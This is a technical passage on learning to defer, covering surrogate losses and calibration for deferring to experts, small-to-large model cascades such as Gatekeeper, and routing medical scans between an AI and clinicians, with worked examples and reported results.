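Training cannot minimize the number of errors directly, because a tiny change to the network usually changes no decisions and so gives no hint of which way to adjust it. Researchers instead minimize a smoother function, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra class. The network computes K + 1 scores, and the softmax function turns them into outputs p_1, …, p_K for the classes and p_d for deferral, which sum to 1. For an example with correct label y, the loss is

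−log p_y − [expert correct] × log p_d,

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term pushes up the output for the correct label, and the second pushes up the deferral output whenever the expert was right. In use, the system takes whichever of the K + 1 options has the largest output. *DeferredSeg* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in medical images, still describes this loss as commonly used.

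Mozannar and Sontag proved that the loss is consistent, meaning that any network that minimizes the expected loss follows the best deferral rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls consistency a "necessary and fundamental" property of a surrogate loss. But the guarantee holds only at the exact minimum, for a network that can represent any function, so it does not cover a network that has learned from limited data and only come close to that minimum.

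The proof also shows what the outputs mean. For a given input, the expected loss is

−q_1 log p_1 − … − q_K log p_K − e log p_d.

The class probabilities sum to 1, so the weights in this formula, including e, sum to 1 + e. Since the outputs must sum to 1, the expected loss is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight:

p_k = q_k / (1 + e) and p_d = e / (1 + e).

Dividing every number by 1 + e does not change their order, so the largest output still marks the best choice.

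Suppose there are two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The ideal outputs are 0.6/1.8 = 0.333 and 0.4/1.8 = 0.222 for the classes and 0.8/1.8 = 0.444 for deferral. The system correctly defers, but its outputs understate both the probability of the more likely class (0.333 instead of 0.6) and the expert's chance of being right (0.444 instead of 0.8).

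This matters when someone needs more than the decision. If consulting the expert carries a penalty equal to 0.15 of an error, deferring is still worthwhile here, because the expert's advantage is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A user who subtracted the raw outputs would find an advantage of only 0.111 and would not defer.

### Estimates above 100%

Rearranging the formula for p_d recovers the expert's accuracy:

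e = p_d / (1 − p_d).

In the example, 0.444/0.556 = 0.8, as it should be. A perfect expert corresponds to a deferral output of 0.5, but the softmax function allows higher outputs, which imply an impossible accuracy. For example, an output of 0.6 implies an expert accuracy of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or 150%.

The conversion also magnifies smaller errors. If the deferral output is 0.494 instead of 0.444, the estimate of the expert's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.98. The system defers for all of these outputs. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) describe the same tolerance for error in language models that pass questions to people. The farther the model's accuracy is from the deferral threshold, the less precise the estimate of that accuracy has to be.

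In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network with the softmax loss on CIFAR-10 and simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten classes and 20% on the rest. The estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1, an impossible value, for 3,940 of the 10,000 test images. Rounding these estimates down to 1 left an ECE of 7.6% and made the system report no risk of error on images where the expert was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

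Reading the deferral output directly as the expert's accuracy, without the conversion, gave much worse calibration. In another simulation, with an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on three, the ECE was 37%. The formula predicts a large error because the ideal deferral output for a perfect expert is only 0.5.

### One-vs-all: a separate question for each output

To fix this, Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, which are whether the input belongs to each of the K classes and whether the expert is right. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−g)), turns each score g into an output u between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the logarithmic losses for all the questions, each equal to −log u if the answer is yes and −log(1 − u) if it is no. Because the logarithmic loss is strictly proper, the ideal outputs are the true probabilities,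 which are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 in the example. Verma and Nalisnick proved that this one-vs-all loss is also consistent. A drawback is that a trained network's class outputs may not sum to 1, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive classes should.

In the first CIFAR-10 simulation, the ECE was 3.0% for one-vs-all and 7.6% for softmax. It was 1.7% and 3.3% with the expert who was always right on seven classes, and 0.7% and 3.7% with an expert who guessed on every image. The researchers also tested both losses on 10,015 images of skin lesions. The simulated expert was a second network that was 74% accurate and saw patient data hidden from the classifier. The distance between the distribution of predicted risks and that of the expert's true risks was 8.0 for one-vs-all and 26.7 for softmax.

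Better calibration did not make the systems less accurate. On skin lesions, photographs of galaxies and offensive tweets, one-vs-all was about as accurate as softmax or more so, whatever limit the researchers set on the share of cases the system could defer. The comparison slightly favored their method, though, because they ran the softmax loss without an adjustable weight that Mozannar and Sontag had found to improve its results.

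### Softmax without the symmetry

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, argue that the problem comes from the symmetry of the loss, which treats deferral as another class, and not from softmax. The class probabilities must sum to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They prove that if a symmetric loss of this family allows the probabilities to be recovered at all, its estimate of the expert's accuracy has no upper limit. Any bounded estimate is then the same estimate with its impossible values replaced, for example by reducing values above 1 to 1. The result also covers the ordinary one-vs-all loss with deferral as an extra class. Verma and Nalisnick's version avoids the problem because it handles the question about the expert differently from the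 questions about the classes.

Cao and colleagues' alternative applies an ordinary softmax to the classes alone. It computes the expert's accuracy as

exp(g_d) / (exp(g_d) + R),

where g_d is the deferral score and R is the sum of the exponentiated class scores, leaving out the highest. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 6 and 4 for the classes and 16 for deferral. The class probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the expert's accuracy is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. If the deferral value were 6, level with the top class, the expert's accuracy would be 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, also level with the top class. Leaving out the highest class score ensures this match, so the largest score always belongs to the option with the highest estimated probability. The loss is the logarithmic loss for the label plus the logarithmic loss for whether the expert was right, and Cao and colleagues prove that it is consistent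 and recovers the true probabilities.

They compared the losses on CIFAR-100 with simulated experts who were 94% or 75% accurate on 60 of the classes and guessed on the rest. They also used a hate speech dataset and ImageNet-16H, with experts based on real annotations. The table gives percentages, and the ECE is for the estimates of the expert's accuracy:

| Test | Measure | Softmax | One-vs-all | Asymmetric softmax |
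|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 94% expert | System error | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.3 |
| | Cases not deferred | 40.3 | 70.4 | 84.7 |
| | ECE | 11.1 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% expert | System error | 24.1 | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| | Cases not deferred | 60.3 | 79.8 | 92.6 |
| | ECE | 18.7 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Hate speech | System error | 8.7 | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| | Cases not deferred | 70.2 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| | ECE | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
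| ImageNet-16H | System error | 15.1 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| | Cases not deferred | 26.4 | 21.6 | 39.5 |
| | ECE | 22.9 | 11.6 | 8.1 |

The asymmetric softmax had the best calibration in all four tests and the lowest error in three. In the fourth, the original softmax had a lower error by less than the variation between runs, but it deferred 60% of the images to the expert, compared with 15% for the asymmetric version. This dependence is a problem if experts are scarce. When the 94% expert could take at most 10% of the images, the system's error rose to 59% with the original softmax, compared with 32% for one-vs-all and 23% for the asymmetric version. A system that must keep cases it would have deferred has to use its classifier on the cases where training did the least to make it accurate.

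### Several experts

A system may have several experts to choose from, such as doctors with different specialties. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) extended both the softmax and the one-vs-all loss to this case and proved both versions consistent. With softmax, the divisor becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. To recover one expert's accuracy, the system divides the deferral output for that expert by 1 minus the sum of all the deferral outputs, so a mistake about one expert affects the estimates for the others.

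Suppose three experts are each right with probability 0.8. Their ideal outputs are 0.8/3.4 = 0.235, and the conversion gives 0.235/(1 − 0.706) = 0.8. If the first expert's output is too high by 0.05, the estimate for each of the other two rises to 0.96, even though their outputs have not changed. One-vs-all estimates each expert's probability of being right separately, so an error in one expert's output does not change the estimates for the others.

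Verma and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four experts, one of whom always guessed. As they made the other three more accurate, the softmax system's calibration error for the guessing expert rose almost in step with their accuracy, and the system estimated that this expert was better than chance. The one-vs-all system still estimated the guessing expert's accuracy well.

The effect on decisions was less uniform. In a second simulation, with between 4 and 20 copies of one expert, the ECE stayed near 2% for one-vs-all and was about 4.5% for softmax. One-vs-all was also more accurate with up to 12 experts, but with 20 the softmax system was the most accurate despite its worse calibration. On skin lesions and galaxies, where the researchers added experts of increasing ability, softmax sometimes did worse than a classifier with no experts, but one-vs-all never did.

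Some systems consult a group of experts and take a majority vote. A simple method that formed the group from the experts' estimated accuracies chose too many experts with both losses, but it came closer to the right number with one-vs-all. A method that tuned its cutoff on separate data worked about equally well with both losses, so tuning made up for poor calibration, much as moving the threshold does for a classifier that abstains.

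### What the repairs cost when there are many experts

Under the best rule, adding an expert can never make the system worse, because the system can always ignore that expert. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that in practice it often does. On ImageNet, they simulated experts who each knew a few dog breeds especially well. As the number of experts grew from 4 to 20, the system's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with softmax and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all. One-vs-all has the better-behaved probabilities, but it made far worse decisions in this test. With real experts on two medical image datasets, error also rose with the number of experts, but at the largest number one-vs-all matched softmax on one dataset and beat it on the other.

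Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to the growing divisor. With 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time, the softmax loss divides the class probabilities by 17. Classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then have ideal outputs of 0.035 and 0.024, which makes it harder to train the network to identify the more likely class. This can't be the whole explanation, because the damage was greater with one-vs-all, which has no divisor. The cause there may be that the outputs share most of the network's layers, and each additional expert adds a competing term to the loss that shapes those layers.

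Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right on each training example. This keeps the divisor at 2 or below, and the error on the dog breeds stayed between 41% and 43% with either loss. But Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, point out that PiCCE lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right, so an expert who starts slightly ahead can stay ahead for no good reason. In their simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that several experts got right.

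Montreuil and colleagues propose what they call a decoupled loss. It trains the classes with an ordinary softmax and gives each expert a separate sigmoid output, as in one-vs-all. It also averages the experts' terms instead of adding them up, so their total weight does not grow with their number. The ideal outputs are again the true probabilities. The researchers compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who added little to one another, because whenever a weaker expert was right, so was every stronger one. The table gives accuracy in percent:

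| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| PiCCE (softmax) | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Softmax | 81.5 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |

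The asymmetric softmax, the best method in Cao and colleagues' tests with one expert, had the least accurate classifier in the table. Its formula for an expert's accuracy includes the class scores, so whenever the network misestimates that accuracy, training adjusts the class scores as well. With 32 experts who tend to be right or wrong together, these adjustments add up.

The differences were much smaller with real people. In a test with 20 human answers per image, the decoupled loss reached 96.2% accuracy, one-vs-all 96.0%, softmax 95.6% and the asymmetric softmax 95.3%. The large drops in accuracy in the simulation were probably due largely to its many near-duplicate experts. The decoupled loss performed best in both tests, so a method can produce accurate probabilities without losing accuracy in deferral. The earlier repairs lost accuracy because of how they combined the scores.

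### Whether the aims conflict

Montreuil and colleagues also prove a bound that links the two aims. With one expert, and equal weight on the class and expert terms, if the decoupled loss is within ε of its minimum, the system's error rate is within √(2ε) of the best possible. For example, a loss within 0.005 of its minimum guarantees an error rate within 0.1 of the best. Training the probabilities towards the truth therefore also moves the decisions towards the best rule.

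Training for decisions alone gives no such assurance about the probabilities. One of the losses in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* is simply 1 minus the total output assigned to options that turned out to be right. In the example with class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an expert at 0.8, its expected value is

1 − 0.6p_1 − 0.4p_2 − 0.8p_d,

which is smallest when p_d = 1. The ideal output would also be 1 if the expert were right only 61% of the time. The loss is consistent, but its outputs identify the best option without indicating how good it is. It also trained poorly in Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, where the classifier was right on about 10% of images, no better than chance.

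When a network is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, then, calibration and selection conflict only because of the choice of loss. The aims themselves can conflict when the classifier is less flexible, which is the situation that led Mozannar and Sontag to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The decoupled loss trains the classifier on every case, whether or not the expert could handle it. In their example of two groups and a straight-line classifier, this would push the classifier towards a compromise that fits neither group. Concentrating on the smaller group would make the system more accurate, but the classifier's confidence would be unreliable on the larger group.

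The adjustable weight in Mozannar and Sontag's loss encourages such specialization. It multiplies the first term of the loss on examples the expert got right, so a weight below 1 makes the network concentrate on those the expert got wrong. Any weight other than 1 also removes the guarantee of consistency. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.9, the expert is right 80% of the time regardless of the true class, and the weight is 0.5. The ideal outputs are proportional to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54 for the class and 0.8 for deferral, so the system defers even though the expert is less accurate than its own classifier. A developer with a small model or little data may still gain more from specialization than they lose from such mistakes. The classifier's poor confidence estimates on deferred cases do harm only when the expert is unavailable and the classifier has to decide those cases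 itself.

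## Small models that pass hard questions to larger ones

The expert that takes the deferred cases can also be a larger model. In a cascade, a small model attempts every question. If its confidence reaches a threshold, the system returns its answer. Otherwise, the system passes the question to a large model. Suppose the small model costs a fifth as much to run as the large one. Sending the large model 30% of the questions then costs half as much as using it for everything (0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5). Sending it all of them costs 1.2 times as much, because both models run on every question.

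Gatekeeper, a method for tuning the small model in a cascade, deliberately reshapes that model's confidence to make deferral easier, whereas the joint losses for deferring to an expert distorted confidence as a side effect.

### The Gatekeeper loss

Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, take a small model that has finished its ordinary training and fine-tune it with a loss made of two terms. If the model answers a training example correctly, the loss is −log p_y, where p_y is its probability for the correct label, so training raises its confidence. If it answers incorrectly, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities and the uniform distribution. With C labels, this is

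p_1 log(C p_1) + … + p_C log(C p_C),

which is zero when every label has probability 1/C and grows as the model favors some labels over others. A weight α between 0 and 1 multiplies the first term, and 1 − α multiplies the second, so a low α puts most of the effort into lowering confidence on errors. For language models, the loss applies to each token, the word or piece of a word that the model predicts next.

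The researchers tested small image classifiers that deferred to larger ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 and TinyImageNet. They also paired the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma language model and tested them on science questions (ARC), broad knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). Finally, they tested two sizes of PaliGemma, which handles images and text, on answering questions about pictures and writing captions.

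The paper's main measure, the deferral score, is based on the cascade's accuracy at every share of deferred questions. A score of 0 means the cascade does no better than deferring questions at random, and 1 means it defers all the small model's errors before any of its correct answers. Lower values of α gave better deferral in all three settings. On ARC, the paper reports a 7-fold improvement on the easier questions and a 10-fold improvement on the harder ones. Since the score is meant to have a maximum of 1, the untuned model can hardly have scored above 0.1 on the harder questions, so its confidence was almost useless for deferral. Telling the model to respond with low confidence when uncertain did not reliably help.

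At high values of α, the small model's accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, but it fell as α was lowered further. Rabanser and colleagues say that the model "unlearns" part of the data and concentrates on easier cases. The training loss helps explain this. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct label on every example, including those the model gets wrong. On those examples, Gatekeeper only flattens the probabilities and doesn't move the model towards the correct label. A wrong answer with nearly uniform probabilities has almost no loss, whereas a correct answer with a confidence of 0.5 has a loss of α log 2.

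The paper describes the method as calibrating the small model, but it reports neither ECE nor a Brier score. It reports deferral, accuracy, AUROC, and how much the confidences of correct and incorrect answers overlap, none of which measures calibration. For the language models, the score that decides deferral is the negative entropy of the model's predictions, averaged over tokens. This score is not a probability and would have to be converted into one before its calibration could be checked.

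### An example with ten classes

The loss itself implies that the tuned confidence will usually be miscalibrated. Take a group of images, each with ten possible labels, that the small model cannot tell apart, so it gives them all the same label with the same confidence p. Suppose a share q of these answers is correct, and the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine labels. If the answer stays fixed, the average loss is smallest when

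p × log(9p / (1 − p)) = [α / (1 − α)] × [q / (1 − q)].

A strictly proper scoring rule would give p = q for every group. Here p depends on α as well:

| Share of answers correct | Confidence, α = 0.1 | Confidence, α = 0.5 | Confidence, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With α = 0.1, the hard group gets a confidence of 0.15, although 40% of its answers are correct. This is close to 0.1, the lowest confidence possible for the top label among ten. With α = 0.9, the same group gets 0.98. A real network will not match these values exactly, but training with this loss moves it towards them.

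Suppose a cascade receives 50 easy questions, which the small model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it answers correctly 40% of the time. The large model is right on 90% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, and the budget allows 50 deferrals. Before tuning, the small model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to 30 easy and 20 hard questions, and 0.6 to the rest. These confidences are calibrated, since the small model correctly answers 27 + 8 = 35 of the 50 questions at 0.7 and 18 + 12 = 30 of the 50 at 0.6. If the cascade sends the questions at 0.6 to the large model, the small model gets 35 right and the large one gets 18 + 24 = 42 right, for a total of 77.

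Now a developer tunes the small model with α = 0.1, and its answers happen to stay the same. The easy questions have a confidence of 0.48 and the hard ones 0.15, so the cascade passes only the hard ones to the large model. It gets 45 + 40 = 85 right, as many as the large model would alone, but the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.34.

This does no harm as long as the confidence only ranks questions. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, however, the tuned cascade would pass all 100 questions to the large model. If the large model were unavailable, a user who saw 15% beside an answer would trust it much less than they should. Rabanser shows in his thesis that someone could also abuse underconfidence by manipulating a model's uncertainty to deny people service while keeping its accuracy high. He proposes calibration audits as part of the defense, but such an audit might also flag a cascade that a developer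 had tuned in good faith.

### What recalibration can restore

In the example, recalibration solves the problem. A developer with enough labeled questions would find that answers with a confidence of 0.48 are right 90% of the time and answers with 0.15 are right 40% of the time, and could replace each confidence with the matching accuracy. This keeps the questions in the same order, so the cascade defers the same ones once the developer adjusts the threshold to match. The formula suggests that this holds more generally, because for any fixed α, p rises whenever q does. In the ideal case, the tuned confidence is a distorted version of the true probability that still ranks questions correctly.

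Recalibration cannot recover differences in confidence that tuning has removed. If tuning assigns the same confidence of 0.15 to hard questions that the small model has different chances of answering correctly, their scores stay tied after recalibration, as scores merged by binning do. Recalibration also cannot restore correct answers that the small model lost during tuning.

A later test of Gatekeeper shows that a high deferral score need not mean good decisions. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tuned small networks with five values of α. The cascade kept every answer with a confidence of at least 0.7:

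| α | Deferral score, CIFAR-10 | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Deferral score, CIFAR-100 | Cascade accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.861 | 58.4% | 0.986 | 68.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.788 | 87.8% | 0.804 | 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 90.0% | 0.748 | 72.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.731 | 91.0% | 0.714 | 73.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.686 | 92.2% | 0.667 | 74.4% |

The cascades with the best deferral scores were the least accurate. One reason may be that the score doesn't depend on how many questions the small model can answer. A small model that was right on one question in 100, and confident only on that one, would score 1 but still pass the other 99 to the larger model.

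On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the cascade was right on only 58.4% of images, although the untuned small network was right on 75.2% and the large one on 94.1%. Deferring too many images cannot be the cause, because deferring more would have brought the accuracy closer to the large network's. At least a third of the images must have received a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.7 or more, which is what the loss is meant to prevent. Mitra and colleagues do not explain this result. The high deferral score suggests that a stricter threshold would have sent many of the wrongly answered images to the large network.

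Deferral also became less reliable on degraded images. For the network tuned with α = 0.9, noise lowered the deferral score on CIFAR-10 from 0.686 to about 0.35. When images deteriorated gradually over a sequence of frames, the cascade sent only 34% to 39% of them to the larger model, instead of 51%, even as its accuracy fell. The small network's confidence exceeded the threshold more often as its input got worse, so recalibrating on clean images would not have helped.

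### When calibrated confidence is the wrong signal

Even a perfectly calibrated small model can defer the wrong questions, because deferral helps only if the large model does better. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for using the large model, measured in errors, to Mozannar and Sontag's rule for deferring to an expert. The cascade should defer when the large model's chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than this penalty. Suppose both models are right half the time on 50 ambiguous questions, and on 50 others the small model is right 70% of the time and the large one 95%. A cascade that defers the least confident half sends the ambiguous questions to the large model and gets 25 + 35 = 60 right, the same as the small model alone. Deferring the other half would give 25 + 47.5 = 72.5.

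Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the small model's chance of being right is a sufficient guide if it ranks questions in the same order as the small model's advantage over the large one. This is the case, for example, when the large model is equally accurate on every question. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives a formula that shows what happens otherwise. If the cascade defers a share d of questions, its error rate is

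(1 − d) × (small model's error rate) + d × (large model's error rate) − A + B.

The first two terms together give the error rate of random deferral. A is the covariance between deferral and the small model's errors, and B is the covariance between deferral and the large model's errors. In the example, A is 5 percentage points and B is about 11, so deferring by confidence is worse than deferring at random. The paper finds that B is usually much smaller than A in practice, which explains why deferring by the small model's confidence often works well.

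Deferring by confidence worked poorly when Jitkrittum and colleagues used a large network that specialized in dogs. They trained it on all the dog pictures in ImageNet but only 2% or 4% of the others, and trained the small network on all the pictures. When the small network passed on the pictures it was least confident about, many were not of dogs, and the large network classified them badly. A rule that compared the two networks' confidences did better because it passed on only dogs. When the large network had also trained on all the pictures, this rule did little better than using the small network's confidence alone.

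Comparing confidences this way means running the large model on every question, which a cascade is meant to avoid. The researchers therefore trained a small auxiliary network to predict the benefit of deferral from the small model's probabilities alone. This network chose when to defer better than confidence did with the dog specialist, when some classes had random labels, and when classes that were rare in training became common in the test. However, it could overfit, and it helped little when the large model was a good generalist. Unlike Gatekeeper, this approach leaves the small model unchanged, so a system can use one number for deferral and show users another that is calibrated.

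Gatekeeper's deferral score also doesn't account for the large model's errors. Suppose the small model answers 65 of 100 questions correctly, and the large model answers those 65 and 20 more correctly. A cascade that is ideal by this score defers the small model's 35 errors in no particular order, so after 20 deferrals it has about 76 right answers. A cascade that deferred the 20 errors the large model could correct would have 85.

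### Calibration and routing in recent language models

Good ranking can be enough for a cascade of language models if the operator tunes the threshold. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), three small models judged whether students' explanations of mathematics problems met a set criterion, and stated the probability that each judgment was correct. Burleigh compared 2,100 judgments with those of human experts:

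| Small model | Accuracy | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 90% | 0.857 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 82% | 0.757 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 99% | 0.678 |

Expected calibration error is at least as large as the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so it was at least 6 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 9 for Gemini. Burleigh tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 and looked for the cheapest one that kept agreement with the experts close to the large model's. This procedure depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, but its cascade's agreement with the experts was not detectably lower than the large GPT-5.4's. The cascade of Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to Opus's agreement at 76% lower cost. Gemini's confidence scores took only three values, and no threshold raised its cascade's agreement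 to the level of the larger Gemini model.

A model that ranks inputs well can still make poor decisions at a fixed threshold. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The model separated prompt injections (inputs meant to hijack a language model) from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the injections. On a test of unfair contract terms, tuning the thresholds on separate data raised the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75.

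Calibration lets an operator calculate the threshold for passing a question to the larger model from costs instead of searching for it. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) uses isotonic regression to convert a language model's token-level uncertainty into a probability of error, with an expected calibration error of 0.03. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a threshold on this probability minimizes cost. Isotonic regression does not improve the ranking of questions by uncertainty, so the benefit comes from a better threshold.

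When a router compares two models, calibration can also change how it ranks questions for deferral. Suppose the small model's true chances of answering two questions correctly are 0.5 and 0.8, and the large model's are 0.7 and 0.9. Deferring the first question gains more, 0.2 against 0.1. If the small model is overconfident and reports 0.8 and 0.9, the apparent gains are −0.1 and 0, so the router ranks the second question higher for deferral. Recalibrating the small model doesn't change the order of its own confidence scores, but it corrects the comparison with the large model. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) tested routing by the difference in confidence between models, including Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Calibration made the routing more consistent, and on several datasets it improved the trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions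 the small model handled.

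## Dividing medical scans between an AI and clinicians

As in a cascade, a hospital that divides scans between an AI and its clinicians should send each scan to whichever is more likely to read it correctly. The goal is complementarity, meaning the human-AI team does better than either would alone. But clinicians rarely attach a numerical confidence to their readings, so the hospital usually has to decide using only the AI's score.

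### What the AI's score must contain

Suppose a clinic receives two kinds of scan in equal numbers. The AI reads 80% of each kind correctly. The clinician reads 95% of the first kind correctly but only 60% of the second, an average of 77.5%. If the clinician takes the first kind and the AI takes the second, the team gets (95 + 80)/2 = 87.5% right.

The clinic can divide the scans this way only if it can tell the two kinds apart. If the AI is right on 80% of the scans of each kind and gives every scan a confidence of 0.8, its confidence is calibrated but the same for both kinds. The best simple choice is then to let the AI read every scan, which gives 80% accuracy. As in learning to defer, the right choice also depends on the clinician's chance of being right, which the AI's confidence does not reflect.

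Now suppose an equally accurate AI reports 0.99 on the first kind and 0.95 on the second. It is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.17. Its AUROC is 0.5, because errors are as common at 0.99 as at 0.95. But the clinic can learn from past cases that the clinician does better on scans scored 0.99 and the AI does better on those scored 0.95. Dividing the scans this way achieves 87.5% accuracy, even though it sends the AI's most confident cases to the clinician.

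Recalibrating this score would do harm because it would replace both 0.99 and 0.95 with 0.8, and the clinic could no longer tell the two kinds of scan apart. The clinic can avoid the conflict by routing scans with the original score and showing people the recalibrated one.

A team that divides scans by the AI's score outperforms both the AI and the clinician only if the AI is better at some scores and the clinician at others. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports such a difference for a system that stages liver fibrosis. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the AI was better at detecting early fibrosis. Dividing the work reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

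### Two calibrated readers can make a worse team

Even if the clinician and the AI both state calibrated probabilities, a hospital cannot safely combine them with a fixed rule chosen without studying past cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for rules that turn several calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Any such rule that is never less accurate than the least accurate member of the team must in effect always follow the same member, except when another member is completely certain.

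An example built with their method has 24 patients. The percentages are each reader's probability that the patient has the disease:

| Patients | Clinician | AI | Have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 70% | None |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | All |
| 7 | 100% | 70% | All |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | None |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | All |
| 7 | 70% | 100% | All |

Both readers are calibrated. The clinician assigns a 40% probability of disease to five patients, two of whom have it, and 70% to ten patients, seven of whom have it. The same counts hold for the AI. Each reader alone makes five errors. A rule that follows whichever reader's estimate is further from 50% makes six, because it diagnoses disease in all six healthy patients. Averaging the two probabilities also produces six.

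The combination of 40% from one reader and 70% from the other occurs only in healthy patients. A hospital with records of both readings and the outcomes could learn this and make no errors. It could not learn this from the readers' calibration, because each reader's calibration is measured separately. Peng and colleagues conclude that guarantees require either independent predictions, which nobody can ensure when two readers look at the same image, or data on how predictions and outcomes occur together.

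The exception for certainty lets the hospital combine the two readers in a limited way. If it follows the clinician except when the AI gives 100%, the errors in the example fall from five to three. Overruling the clinician at 95% would not be safe in general, because the AI's errors at that level may fall in the cases where the two disagree. The theorem applies only when performance is measured by counting errors. Under the Brier score, the average of the two probabilities can never do worse than the worse reader.

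### How CoDoC learns when to defer

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google and DeepMind, learns from data on both the diagnostic AI and the clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. It does not use the scans. As Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs three pieces of information about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and whether the patient had the disease, which a biopsy or later follow-up can establish.

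The aim is to improve sensitivity, the share of sick patients the system identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. The developer gives sensitivity a weight λ between 0 and 1, and specificity a weight of 1 − λ. The AI has its own threshold, above which it reads a scan as showing disease. Below the threshold, the AI clears everyone, so asking a clinician can only add positive readings, some right and some wrong. It follows that CoDoC should defer a score below the threshold when

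λ × (share of all sick patients who have this score and whom the clinician would identify)

is larger than

(1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician would wrongly flag).

When the AI's score is above the threshold, a clinician can only change a positive reading to a negative one. In this range, CoDoC weighs the healthy patients the clinician would clear against the sick patients the clinician would miss.

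Suppose the AI's threshold is 0.6, so it reads scores between 0.4 and 0.5 as negative. Suppose also that deferring these scans to the clinician would catch another 4% of all sick patients but wrongly flag another 1% of all healthy patients. Sensitivity would then rise by 4 percentage points and specificity would fall by 1. CoDoC defers if it weights the two equally. With λ = 0.1, sensitivity has a weight of 0.1 and specificity a weight of 0.9, so the gain counts as 0.4 and the loss as 0.9, and CoDoC accepts the AI's reading.

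CoDoC needs a score that separates the cases the clinician reads better from those the AI reads better. The AI doesn't need to be calibrated, because this comparison doesn't use the score as a probability.

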